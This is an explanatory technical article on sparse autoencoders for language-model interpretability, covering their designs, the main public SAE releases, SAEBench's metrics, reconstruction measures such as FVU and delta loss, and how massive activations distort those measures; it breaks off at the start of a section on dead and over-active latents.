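# Benchmarking the quality of openly released sparse autoencoders

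## Sparse autoencoders and the public releases

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal numbers of a larger one in a form people can inspect. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks produce their outputs, train SAEs on language models and study the SAEs' units one at a time. Training is expensive, so most people who use SAEs download them. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, EleutherAI, Alibaba's Qwen team and others have published hundreds of them, usually in sets called suites. The suites differ in size, design and training text, and users have to judge which SAEs are good.

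### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, the activation vector, which changes from layer to layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in many SAE studies, the vector has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers. Each layer has two sublayers. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones only through this stream.

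Single entries of the activation vector are hard to interpret because one entry often takes large values in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the model represents features (concepts such as "French text") as directions in activation space, and represents more features than the space has dimensions.

Superposition can work because a space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304 = 1/48, or 0.02, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. Suppose 20 features are present on a token, each with strength 1. Measuring the vector along the direction of an absent feature should give 0 but gives an error of about √20/48, or 0.09, which is small compared with the 1 that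 a present feature would give. With 2,000 features present, the error would be about 0.93 and the measurement would be useless. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that the model may represent a very large number of concepts but only a few can be present on any one token.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) cites several lines of evidence that a significant fraction of language-model activations have this structure, but does not say that all of them do.

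### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE attempts to recover the list of present features from the mixed vector. It has two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries into a much longer list $f(x)$ with $M$ entries, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each of the $M$ units is called a latent. A latent's activation value is its entry in $f(x)$, and its decoder direction is its column of $W_{dec}$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation value, plus $b_{dec}$.

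The number $M$ is the SAE's width, and L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. An SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 82 uses half a percent of its latents on an average token. The widest SAE that Lieberum and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B has 1,048,576 latents. Its two matrices hold about 4.8 billion weights, nearly twice as many as the language model.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

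$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, $S$ measures how active the latents are, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss penalises that activity. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts, so people find out after training what a latent responds to, if anything recognisable, by looking at the text on which it fires. In an example from *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a Qwen3 model had answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by activation strength on the faulty answer and found a strongly active one for Chinese text (number 6159). When they suppressed it while the model generated the answer again, the Chinese disappeared.

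Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for a unit of the SAE and "feature" for a concept that the language model supposedly represents, because the two may not match. Many other papers, including those on the Qwen suites, use "feature" for both.

### How the designs differ

The releases use several versions of $\sigma$ and $S$, and a toy case with two dimensions and three latents shows how they differ. The decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same directions. The activation is (3, 4), which is five times the third direction, so the encoder's raw scores are 3, 4 and 5. Ideally, only the third latent should be active, with a value of 5.

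ReLU, the original choice, leaves positive scores unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. All three latents are then active, and the reconstruction is (6, 8), twice the correct size. Adding an offset of −4.5 to every latent sets the first two to zero but also reduces the third to 0.5. Training produces better weights than these, but the L1 penalty used in ReLU SAEs creates a similar problem. This penalty is the sum of the activation values, so it depends on how large the activations are as well as how many there are. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that it shrinks every positive activation towards zero.

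Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest scores and zeroes the rest. With $k$ = 1, the toy SAE returns (3, 4) exactly. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, and whoever trains the SAE sets L0 directly, but every token gets the same number of latents, whether the token is a comma or a technical term.

BatchTopK relaxes that restriction by applying the limit to a whole batch of tokens. With $k$ = 50 and a batch of four tokens, it keeps the 200 largest activations across the batch, so one token may have 80 active latents and another 20.

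JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. A score above the threshold passes unchanged and anything below it becomes zero, so a threshold of 4.5 also solves the toy case. The penalty is L0 itself, the number of active latents. This count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate gradient (a straight-through estimator) to adjust the thresholds.

Matryoshka SAEs change the loss and can use any of these activation functions. The loss requires the first few thousand latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and requires the same of each successively larger group that includes them, up to the full width. The early latents have to cover general concepts because they must reconstruct the activation without the later ones. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed both Matryoshka SAEs and BatchTopK in 2024.

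### The public suites

*Gemma Scope* was the first large open suite. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, on the attention head outputs, the MLP outputs, and the residual stream after the MLP. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions at different L0 levels. Training used 4 billion tokens for the narrowest SAEs, 16 billion for those with a million latents, and 8 billion for the rest. The project used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

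The makers reported the quality of these SAEs mainly as curves of error against L0. Delta loss, the rise in the language model's prediction error when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, was consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs than for those at the other two sites, although the share of variance left unexplained was about the same. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that errors in the residual stream do more harm. A large error in one sublayer's output is small relative to the running total in the residual stream, while an error in that total affects every later layer.

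*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports outside measurements of some of the same SAEs, from a test of 44 released SAEs on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the 16k-wide SAE labelled with an L0 of 41 left 24% of the variance unexplained, and the one labelled 82 left 21%. Their measured L0 closely matched the labels, but at layer 6, a 64k-wide SAE labelled 107 had a measured L0 of 118. The L0 in a file name was measured on text the makers chose, and it can differ on other text.

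*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Every layer has SAEs with 16k and 256k latents, and four layers per model have a finer range of widths and L0 levels. The SAEs use JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty aimed at latents that fire very often, and report that an aggressive version of it removed every latent firing on more than 10% of tokens. They made the SAEs for the instruction-tuned models by training the base-model SAEs further on chat data. The suite also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, and variants that span several layers. In the *Gemma Scope 2* model card, Google recommends starting with 64k or 256k latents and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks.

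*Llama Scope* (2024), from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, provides 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The team trained them as TopK SAEs and then replaced the top-$k$ rule with a JumpReLU threshold, which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has published SAEs for Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and its own small Pythia models. These come with far less documentation, and some are unfinished. According to the model card of *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, only the SAE for layer 24 completed its training run of about 8.5 billion tokens. The SAEs for the other layers are early checkpoints, last uploaded at step 7,000. All of them load with the same command, so a user who skips the card could easily study an unfinished SAE by mistake. For Llama 3.1 8B, *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x* covers only two MLP layers, 23 and 29. A separate SAE with 262k latents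 covers the residual stream at layer 29. Its page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the latents of published SAEs, is titled *29-ELEUTHER_GP-RES-262K* and describes it as Multi-TopK, a variant trained with more than one value of $k$.

OpenAI's suite covers GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Gao and colleagues' best-known results come from a different SAE, which they trained on GPT-4 with 16 million latents but did not release. Only 7% of its latents were dead, meaning they had not fired in 10 million tokens. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions made GPT-4's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Yet the SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered, a common measure that compares this damage with the damage from deleting the activations.

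Most of the newer releases are for Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope*, from May 2026, is the largest, with SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but only for the residual stream. The Qwen Team report a "negligible" number of dead latents for almost all of the SAEs. They also removed extremely large activations from the training data. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, most of these came from the first token of a text. Lieberum and colleagues likewise left out the special token that opens each sequence. Running either suite on whole sequences, including the first token, therefore gives the SAEs a kind of input that was excluded from their training.

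In June 2026, a second Alibaba group announced SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and promised the weights "in the coming months". They trained the SAEs on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. Raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained, but it generally improved the language model's predictions. The attention SAEs harmed the predictions more than the residual-stream and MLP ones did, which is the reverse of the ordering in *Gemma Scope*. However, He and colleagues took the attention output after its final linear transformation, while Lieberum and colleagues took it before. Whether or not this explains the reversal, a rule of thumb from one suite may not hold for another.

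Individuals publish SAEs too. Andy Arditi released BatchTopK SAEs for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in September 2025, and Neuronpedia now hosts David Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. The company Goodfire has contributed SAEs for two Llama models, described in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Some uploads serve a narrow purpose. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* contains 64 SAEs, each trained on 110 million tokens of programming text, compared with billions of tokens for the large suites. It reports that the checkpoints from 50 million tokens reconstruct the model's "thinking" text better than the final ones.

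| Suite | Language models | Layers and sites | Widths | Design and L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | All layers; attention, MLP, residual stream | 16k to 1M | JumpReLU, several L0 levels per SAE |
| Gemma Scope, smaller sets | Gemma 2 27B; 9B instruction-tuned | Three layers each; residual stream | 131k; 16k and 131k | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | All layers; attention, MLP, residual stream | 16k and 256k; up to 1M on four layers | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, target L0 of 10 to 150 |
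| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | All layers and sublayers | 32k, 128k | TopK converted to JumpReLU |
| EleutherAI | Llama 3 8B | Residual stream; layer 24 complete | 131k | TopK |
| EleutherAI | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP at layers 23 and 29; residual stream at 29 | 131k; 262k | TopK; Multi-TopK |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 small | Residual stream and sublayer outputs | 32k, 128k | TopK |
| Arditi | gpt-oss-20b | Residual stream | 131k | BatchTopK |
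| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All layers; residual stream | 32k to 128k | TopK, L0 of 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (announced) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B | All layers and three sites; for 8B, residual stream at layers 0 to 8 | 16k, 65k (1.7B) | JumpReLU, target L0 of 80 or 160 (1.7B) |
| Qwen3.8-27B-Scope | Qwen3.8-27B | All 64 layers | 40,960 | TopK, L0 of 50 |

### The missing ground truth

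Nobody can test an SAE directly by comparing its latents with the features that the language model actually uses, because there is no list of those features to serve as an answer key, as human-labelled photographs do for an image classifier. SAEs are trained in order to find those features.

Every quality score is therefore a measurable proxy for the property people care about. The training loss is itself a proxy, and Gao and colleagues show how it can fail. An SAE of unlimited width that uses one latent per token could assign a separate latent to every activation vector that ever occurs. Its reconstruction would be perfect and its L0 would be 1, the best possible values, but it would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model organises concepts. Real SAEs are nowhere near that extreme, but a wider SAE has more room to reduce its error in this way, so Gao and colleagues call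 it unfair to compare reconstruction error across widths.

One way around the problem is to pick concepts that people can label, such as the sentiment of a review or the first letter of a word, and check whether the SAE has latents for them. This gives firmer answers, but only about a tiny part of the SAE. It also assumes that the language model represents those concepts as people do. Gao and colleagues concede that their own test of this type "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural".

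The makers of the largest suites acknowledge that there is "no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for an SAE or its latents. McDougall and colleagues write this when introducing their evaluations, and Lieberum and colleagues had used the same words a year earlier.

### SAEBench

*SAEBench* is the main attempt to compare the available proxies side by side. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led the work, with thirteen co-authors, as part of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They released a beta version on 10 December 2024 (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024). Version 1.0 followed in March 2025, and they presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). They objected that most papers proposing a new SAE design showed only that it reconstructed activations better at a given L0.

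The benchmark has eight metrics:

- Loss recovered: how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, read together with L0.
- Automated interpretability: whether a language model can use its own written description of a latent to pick out the passages where that latent fires.
- Sparse probing: whether one, two or five latents are enough for a simple classifier to recognise a known concept.
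- Feature absorption: how far a general latent, such as one for words that start with S, fails on some of its cases because more specific latents have taken them over.
- RAVEL: whether changing latents can alter one fact about a thing, for instance that Paris is in France, and leave others alone, such as the language people speak there.
- Unlearning: how much knowledge of dangerous biology the language model loses, with other subjects intact, when selected latents are forced to negative values.
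- Spurious correlation removal: whether zeroing a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender.
- Targeted probe perturbation: whether zeroing the latents for one category harms the classifier for that category and no other.

Karvonen and colleagues wanted people to run their benchmark routinely, so they limited the whole set of tasks to one to two hours per SAE. They kept several tasks on which simpler methods beat SAEs, some of them as diagnostics rather than practical uses.

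Karvonen and colleagues also trained over 200 SAEs. Designs are hard to compare using the public suites, because a JumpReLU SAE from Google and a TopK SAE from OpenAI also differ in language model, width and training text. The SAEBench set varies one thing at a time. It covers seven designs (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka BatchTopK) at widths of 4k, 16k and 65k and a range of L0 levels, all on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The tradeoff is smaller scale, with each SAE trained on 500 million tokens, compared with 4 billion or more for those in Gemma Scope. They also ran the benchmark on part of Gemma Scope, at widths from 16k to 1M.

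They decline to combine the eight results into one score. The metrics use different scales and some are much noisier than others, so any total would depend on arbitrary weights. Users also have different needs. Lower L0 often makes latents easier for people to interpret, while higher L0 improves reconstruction and reduces absorption. An average would hide this tradeoff from a user who needs only one of the two.

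## Reconstruction error and sparsity

Nearly every SAE release reports how accurately the SAEs reconstruct activations and how many latents they use. These scores correspond to the two parts of the training loss, require no labelled concepts, and are less noisy than most alternatives. But accuracy can be defined in several ways, and the ranking of the same SAEs can depend on the definition.

### Error in the activation

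Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, averaged over tokens:

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

An MSE of 100 could be excellent or terrible, depending on how large the activations are. McDougall and colleagues note that activation sizes can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) corrects for this by dividing the MSE by the error of always predicting the average activation $\bar{x}$:

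$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 500 from their mean, an MSE of 100 gives a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.2. An SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 0. One that ignores its input and always returns the mean activation scores 1, and an SAE with a larger error than that scores above 1. "Variance explained" is 1 minus the FVU.

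Gao and colleagues calculate the ratio after rescaling every activation to the same length, so a huge activation counts no more than any other. Google DeepMind's suites use the activations at their original lengths. The two versions can give very different results.

FVU also weights errors in all directions equally, although some directions affect the later layers of the language model more than others. Suppose an activation has two entries and the later layers use only the first. If one SAE is off by 1 on only the first entry and another is off by 1 on only the second, they have the same FVU, but only the first SAE's error changes the model's output.

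### Error in the predictions

To measure the effect on the output, researchers run the language model on some text, replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, and let the remaining layers run. They compare the model's cross-entropy loss with and without the replacement. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text.

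Let $H_{orig}$ be the loss of the intact model, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ the loss when the activation is all zeros. Then:

$$\text{delta loss} = H^* - H_{orig}$$

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

In an invented example, a model's loss is 2.5 when intact, 12.0 with the activation deleted, and 2.7 with the reconstruction. Loss recovered is (2.7 − 12.0) / (2.5 − 12.0) = 9.3 / 9.5, or about 0.98, which looks nearly perfect. Delta loss is 0.2, so the model's typical probability for the correct token has fallen by about 18%. Another SAE with a loss of 3.5 would have five times the delta loss and still have a loss recovered of 0.89.

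The score is high because deleting the activation raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The score also depends on where in the model the SAE is applied. If deleting a single MLP output raised the loss only from 2.5 to 3.5, the same delta loss of 0.2 would give a loss recovered of 0.80. Loss recovered is therefore a poor way to compare SAEs at different sites, and delta loss should be reported with it.

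Delta loss also does not measure any error that leaves the model's predictions on the test text unchanged. If an SAE lost a concept that matters on one token in 10,000, and this raised the loss on that token by 2, delta loss would rise by only 0.0002. A destructive change can even lower the loss. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan removed the second-largest direction of variation from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and the model's loss on Wikipedia text fell from 2.76 to 2.67.

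Cross-entropy also considers only the token that actually came next. Suppose the intact model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.3 and "fish" 0.2, and with the reconstruction these become 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the next word is "cat", delta loss is zero, although the model now prefers "fish" to "dog". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

$$D_{KL}(P_{SAE} \,\Vert\, P_{orig}) = \sum_i P_{SAE}(i)\,\ln\frac{P_{SAE}(i)}{P_{orig}(i)}$$

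Here it is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.17. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. Karvonen and colleagues turn it into a score by comparing it with the divergence after deletion:

$$\text{KL-divergence score} = 1 - \frac{D_{KL}(P_{SAE} \,\Vert\, P_{orig})}{D_{KL}(P_{ablated} \,\Vert\, P_{orig})}$$

This score has the same problem as loss recovered, because it depends on how much deletion damages the model's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model had a larger KL divergence but scored better, because deletion changed that model's predictions much more.

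| Measure | Perfect value | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0 | Size of the error in the activation | Whether the error is large for that layer |
| FVU | 0 | Error as a share of the activation's variance | Whether later layers use what is lost |
| Delta loss | 0 | Damage to the prediction of the actual next token | Errors that do not matter on the test text; changes among the other candidate tokens |
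| KL-divergence score | 1 | Changes anywhere in the predicted distribution, relative to deletion | How large the damage is in absolute terms |
| Loss recovered | 1 | Damage to the next-token prediction, relative to deletion | How large the damage is in absolute terms |

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues measured FVU and delta loss on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. FVU was roughly the same for residual-stream, MLP and attention SAEs, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual-stream ones. Lieberum and colleagues had found the same pattern in the first Gemma Scope. FVU alone is therefore a poor guide to which site's SAEs increase the model's loss least.

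The measures agree better within one design. Gao and colleagues found that when they held L0 fixed and varied only the width, delta loss and KL divergence followed a clean power law in MSE. But the relationship changes between designs. At the same MSE and an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs harmed GPT-2 small's predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions did.

Some SAEs also train directly on the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues finetuned a few of theirs with this loss:

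$$\mathcal{L}_{finetune} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}$$

The factor $\alpha$ rescales the KL term to the same size as the MSE, so $\beta$ = 1 gives the two equal weight. An SAE finetuned this way should have a lower delta loss than one with the same FVU that was trained only to reconstruct, so comparing the two is unfair.

### The sparsity-fidelity curve

All of these errors tend to fall as L0 rises, because the decoder has more directions to combine on each token. An error figure therefore means little without the SAE's L0. Researchers usually train several SAEs that differ only in L0 and plot error against L0. The result is called the sparsity-fidelity curve, and a design with a lower curve is better by this standard. The OpenMOSS team calls the trade-off a "canonical" metric in *Llama Scope*.

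Comparing SAEs at different L0s can be misleading. Delisle and Tan measured Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Those with 16k latents had an FVU of 24.5% at an L0 of 42 and 20.6% at 82, while those with 64k latents had 21.3% at 38 and 17.7% at 74. The 16k SAE at 82 has a slightly lower FVU than the 64k SAE at 38, but the wider SAEs are clearly more accurate at the same L0. Gao and colleagues handle such mismatches by drawing a straight line between the measured points on logarithmic axes. At an L0 of 60, this gives an FVU of about 22.3% for the 16k SAEs and 18.7% for the 64k SAEs.

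Changing a TopK SAE's $k$ after training is not a reliable way to match L0. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction improved slightly when $k$ was raised just above its training value, then became much worse as $k$ increased further. Multi-TopK training mostly fixes this but makes reconstruction at the original $k$ slightly worse.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing new designs across L0 values from 20 to 200. In their own set, BatchTopK reconstructed best at L0 values below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of the gaps nearly disappeared, and only P-anneal and ReLU remained clearly behind. They call the curve of reconstruction against sparsity "necessary but not sufficient", partly because the designs that do best on it do not always do best on other scores.

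### The two trivial solutions

Both ends of the curve have perfect but uninformative solutions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which Karvonen and colleagues include as a baseline, is the one at the high end. It rewrites each activation in terms of the directions along which activations vary most. With all its components, PCA reconstructs perfectly, but the problem is obvious from its L0, which is about equal to the number of entries in the activation (2,304 for Gemma 2 2B).

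The lookup-table SAE described earlier, with unlimited width and an L0 of 1, is at the other extreme and is harder to detect because it scores perfectly on every measure in this section. Its MSE, FVU and delta loss are all 0, and its loss recovered and KL-divergence score are both 1.

L0 does not reveal the problem because it counts the active latents but not the latents they were chosen from. There are about 2^486 ways to choose 50 latents from 16,384, and about 2^586 ways to choose 50 from 65,536. Quadrupling the width therefore lets the choice of latents convey 100 more bits, while L0 stays at 50. This is why a wider SAE can have a lower error without having found better concepts. Real SAEs are far from the extreme case, in which an SAE with an L0 of 1 would need about 2^486 latents to have as many choices as the 16,384-latent SAE.

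Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-4 point the same way. They fitted the normalised MSE of SAEs with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active, to this formula:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

With about a million latents and $k$ = 32, the formula gives an error of 0.36. Making the SAE 16 times wider reduces this to 0.30, while raising $k$ to 128 at the original width reduces it to 0.28. The last term does not depend on width, so at $k$ = 32 the fit predicts an error of at least 0.20 however wide the SAE becomes. A true lookup table would have no such minimum error, so the SAEs in the fit were not approaching a lookup table, though a formula fitted to finite SAEs may not hold at unlimited width. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of the minimum error may come from unstructured noise in the activations.

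### How the test text changes the figures

The same SAE can score very differently under different test conditions, and these conditions are not standardized. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens. SAEBench uses 128-token sequences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with 3,200 sequences for loss recovered and 32,000 for L0. Gemma Scope 2 uses 1,024-token sequences from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training text. SAEBench and Gemma Scope 2 exclude special tokens, such as those marking the start and end of a sequence, because some SAEs were not trained on them.

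Delisle and Tan tested one released SAE for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents and a $k$ of 32, at three context lengths:

| Context length | Tokens counted | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 2.4% |
| 128 | All but the first | 4.0% |
| 512 | All | 6.3% |
| 512 | All but the first | 8.6% |
| 2,049 | All | 11.9% |

The SAE seems five times as accurate on short contexts as on long ones, mostly because of the total variance, which is the denominator of FVU. The first token of a sequence often has an enormous activation, which greatly increases the variance, and the SAE reconstructs that activation well. First tokens make up a larger share of the tokens when contexts are short, so the error is divided by a larger variance.

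L0 also varies with the text, so SAEs matched by their labels can still differ in L0. One Gemma Scope SAE at layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B is labeled with an L0 of 75, but Delisle and Tan measured 89, nearly 20% more.

### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan study massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector, at a few positions in the text. Early MLP layers produce them, and the model uses them as attention sinks. Attention heads must distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens, and much of the surplus goes to these positions.

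Because of these values, most of the variance can lie along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of the ten models in the study, PC1's share of the variance, $w_1$, ranged from about 70% to 99.9%. Delisle and Tan separate the error along PC1 from the error in all other directions, which they call content FVU:

$$\text{FVU}_{total} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{PC1} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{content}$$

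Suppose that the total variance is 1,000, of which 990 lies along PC1. An SAE reconstructs PC1 perfectly and has an error of 2 in the other directions. Its total FVU is 2/1,000, or 0.2%, but its content FVU is 2/10, or 20%. When an SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, content FVU is about 1/(1 − $w_1$) times total FVU, or 100 times here, where $w_1$ is 0.99.

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layer of each model, using 5 million tokens from WikiText-103 and a $k$ of 64. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activation had entries. For most models they trained five SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B had a total FVU of 0.04% but a content FVU of 33%.

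PC1 can have a large effect on a model's loss. When Delisle and Tan replaced its value in Qwen-2.5-7B with the average, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. An SAE could therefore also gain much of its loss-recovered score just by reconstructing that one direction. But in some models PC1 contains almost nothing specific to the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing its value with the average for the same position in the sequence left the loss unchanged at 2.60.

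#### Effects on training

Massive activations also affect which latents an SAE learns. A single latent pointing along PC1 can reconstruct a massive activation, but so can several latents that point only partly along PC1, if their perpendicular components cancel. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). Two latents with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with a value of 10, reconstruct it exactly. TopK does not favor the single latent, because it limits only the number of active latents and $k$ is much larger than two.

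Removing one of the two latents changes the reconstruction to (5, −8.7). This adds a large sideways error, so the latent looks very important to the model. Many researchers use this kind of test to choose which latents to study. Different training runs also produce different sideways directions. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

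An L1 penalty discourages this arrangement because the two latents' values add up to 20, while a single aligned latent would need a value of only 10. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs, the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run rose from 6% to 95%. Total FVU remained at 0.48%, and L0 changed only from 64.0 to 63.5. These standard scores therefore did not show whether an SAE's most prominent latents were reproducible or mostly dependent on the random seed.

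#### Bypassing the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models where the most important latents had been less reproducible than average, the share with a match rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Content FVU and delta loss also fell in every model they tested for both, though usually not by much:

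| Model | PC1 share of variance | Total FVU, standard | Content FVU, standard → bypass | Delta loss, standard → bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% → 13.7% | 0.081 → 0.074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% → 22.3% | 0.108 → 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% → 24.3% | 0.089 → 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% → 21.8% | 0.115 → 0.065 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% → 20.6% | 0.089 → 0.084 |

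The standard SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B has less than a hundredth of the total FVU of the one for Gemma 2 2B, but its content FVU and delta loss are worse. Content FVU also does not reliably predict delta loss across models. Pythia-70M had the lowest content FVU in the study, at 11%, but a delta loss of 0.18.

Bypassing gives the SAE one extra number per token, the PC1 value, which could explain some of the improvement. Delisle and Tan checked this by reducing $k$ to 63 on four models. Three of them kept between 68% and 80% of the gain in content FVU, and Qwen-2.5-7B kept 99%. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions that overlapped with PC1.

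#### The released SAEs

These SAEs are smaller than the public ones and were trained more briefly, so Delisle and Tan also measured released suites. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, content FVU was typically only 2% to 5% higher than total FVU, in relative terms. OpenAI's figure is low because of its rescaling. On the original activations, content FVU for the same GPT-2 SAE was 10.9 times the total. For Gemma Scope 2, content FVU was typically about twice the total.

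That is enough to change how two SAEs compare. One Gemma Scope 2 SAE for the middle of Gemma 3 1B has an FVU of 17% at an L0 of 22, while a *Llama Scope* SAE for the middle of Llama-3.1-8B has 37% at an L0 of 32. Their content FVUs are much closer, at 36% and 38%, so most of the apparent gap comes from PC1. This does not show that the two SAEs are equally good, because the models and widths also differ.

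For Qwen-Scope, FVU can depend heavily on which tokens are included. Its makers removed large activations from the training data but did not specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried excluding activations more than five times the median size, which removed about 0.8% of tokens. For the $k$ = 50 SAE at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, this lowered FVU from 102%, which is worse than always predicting the average, to 24%. At layer 18, the same exclusion raised FVU from 23% to 33%.

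People who download an SAE cannot retrain it with a bypass, but they can leave the affected latents out of importance rankings, which does not change the SAE or its reconstructions. Delisle and Tan excluded every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed 0.7% to 3.9% of the active latents in their own SAEs. Of the 50 most important remaining latents, 77.5% to 96% had a match in another training run.

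## Latents that never fire and latents that fire too often

Reconstruction error and L0 describe an SAE as a whole, and two SAEs with the same scores can use their latents very differently. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, L0 is the sum of these shares:

$$\text{L0} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

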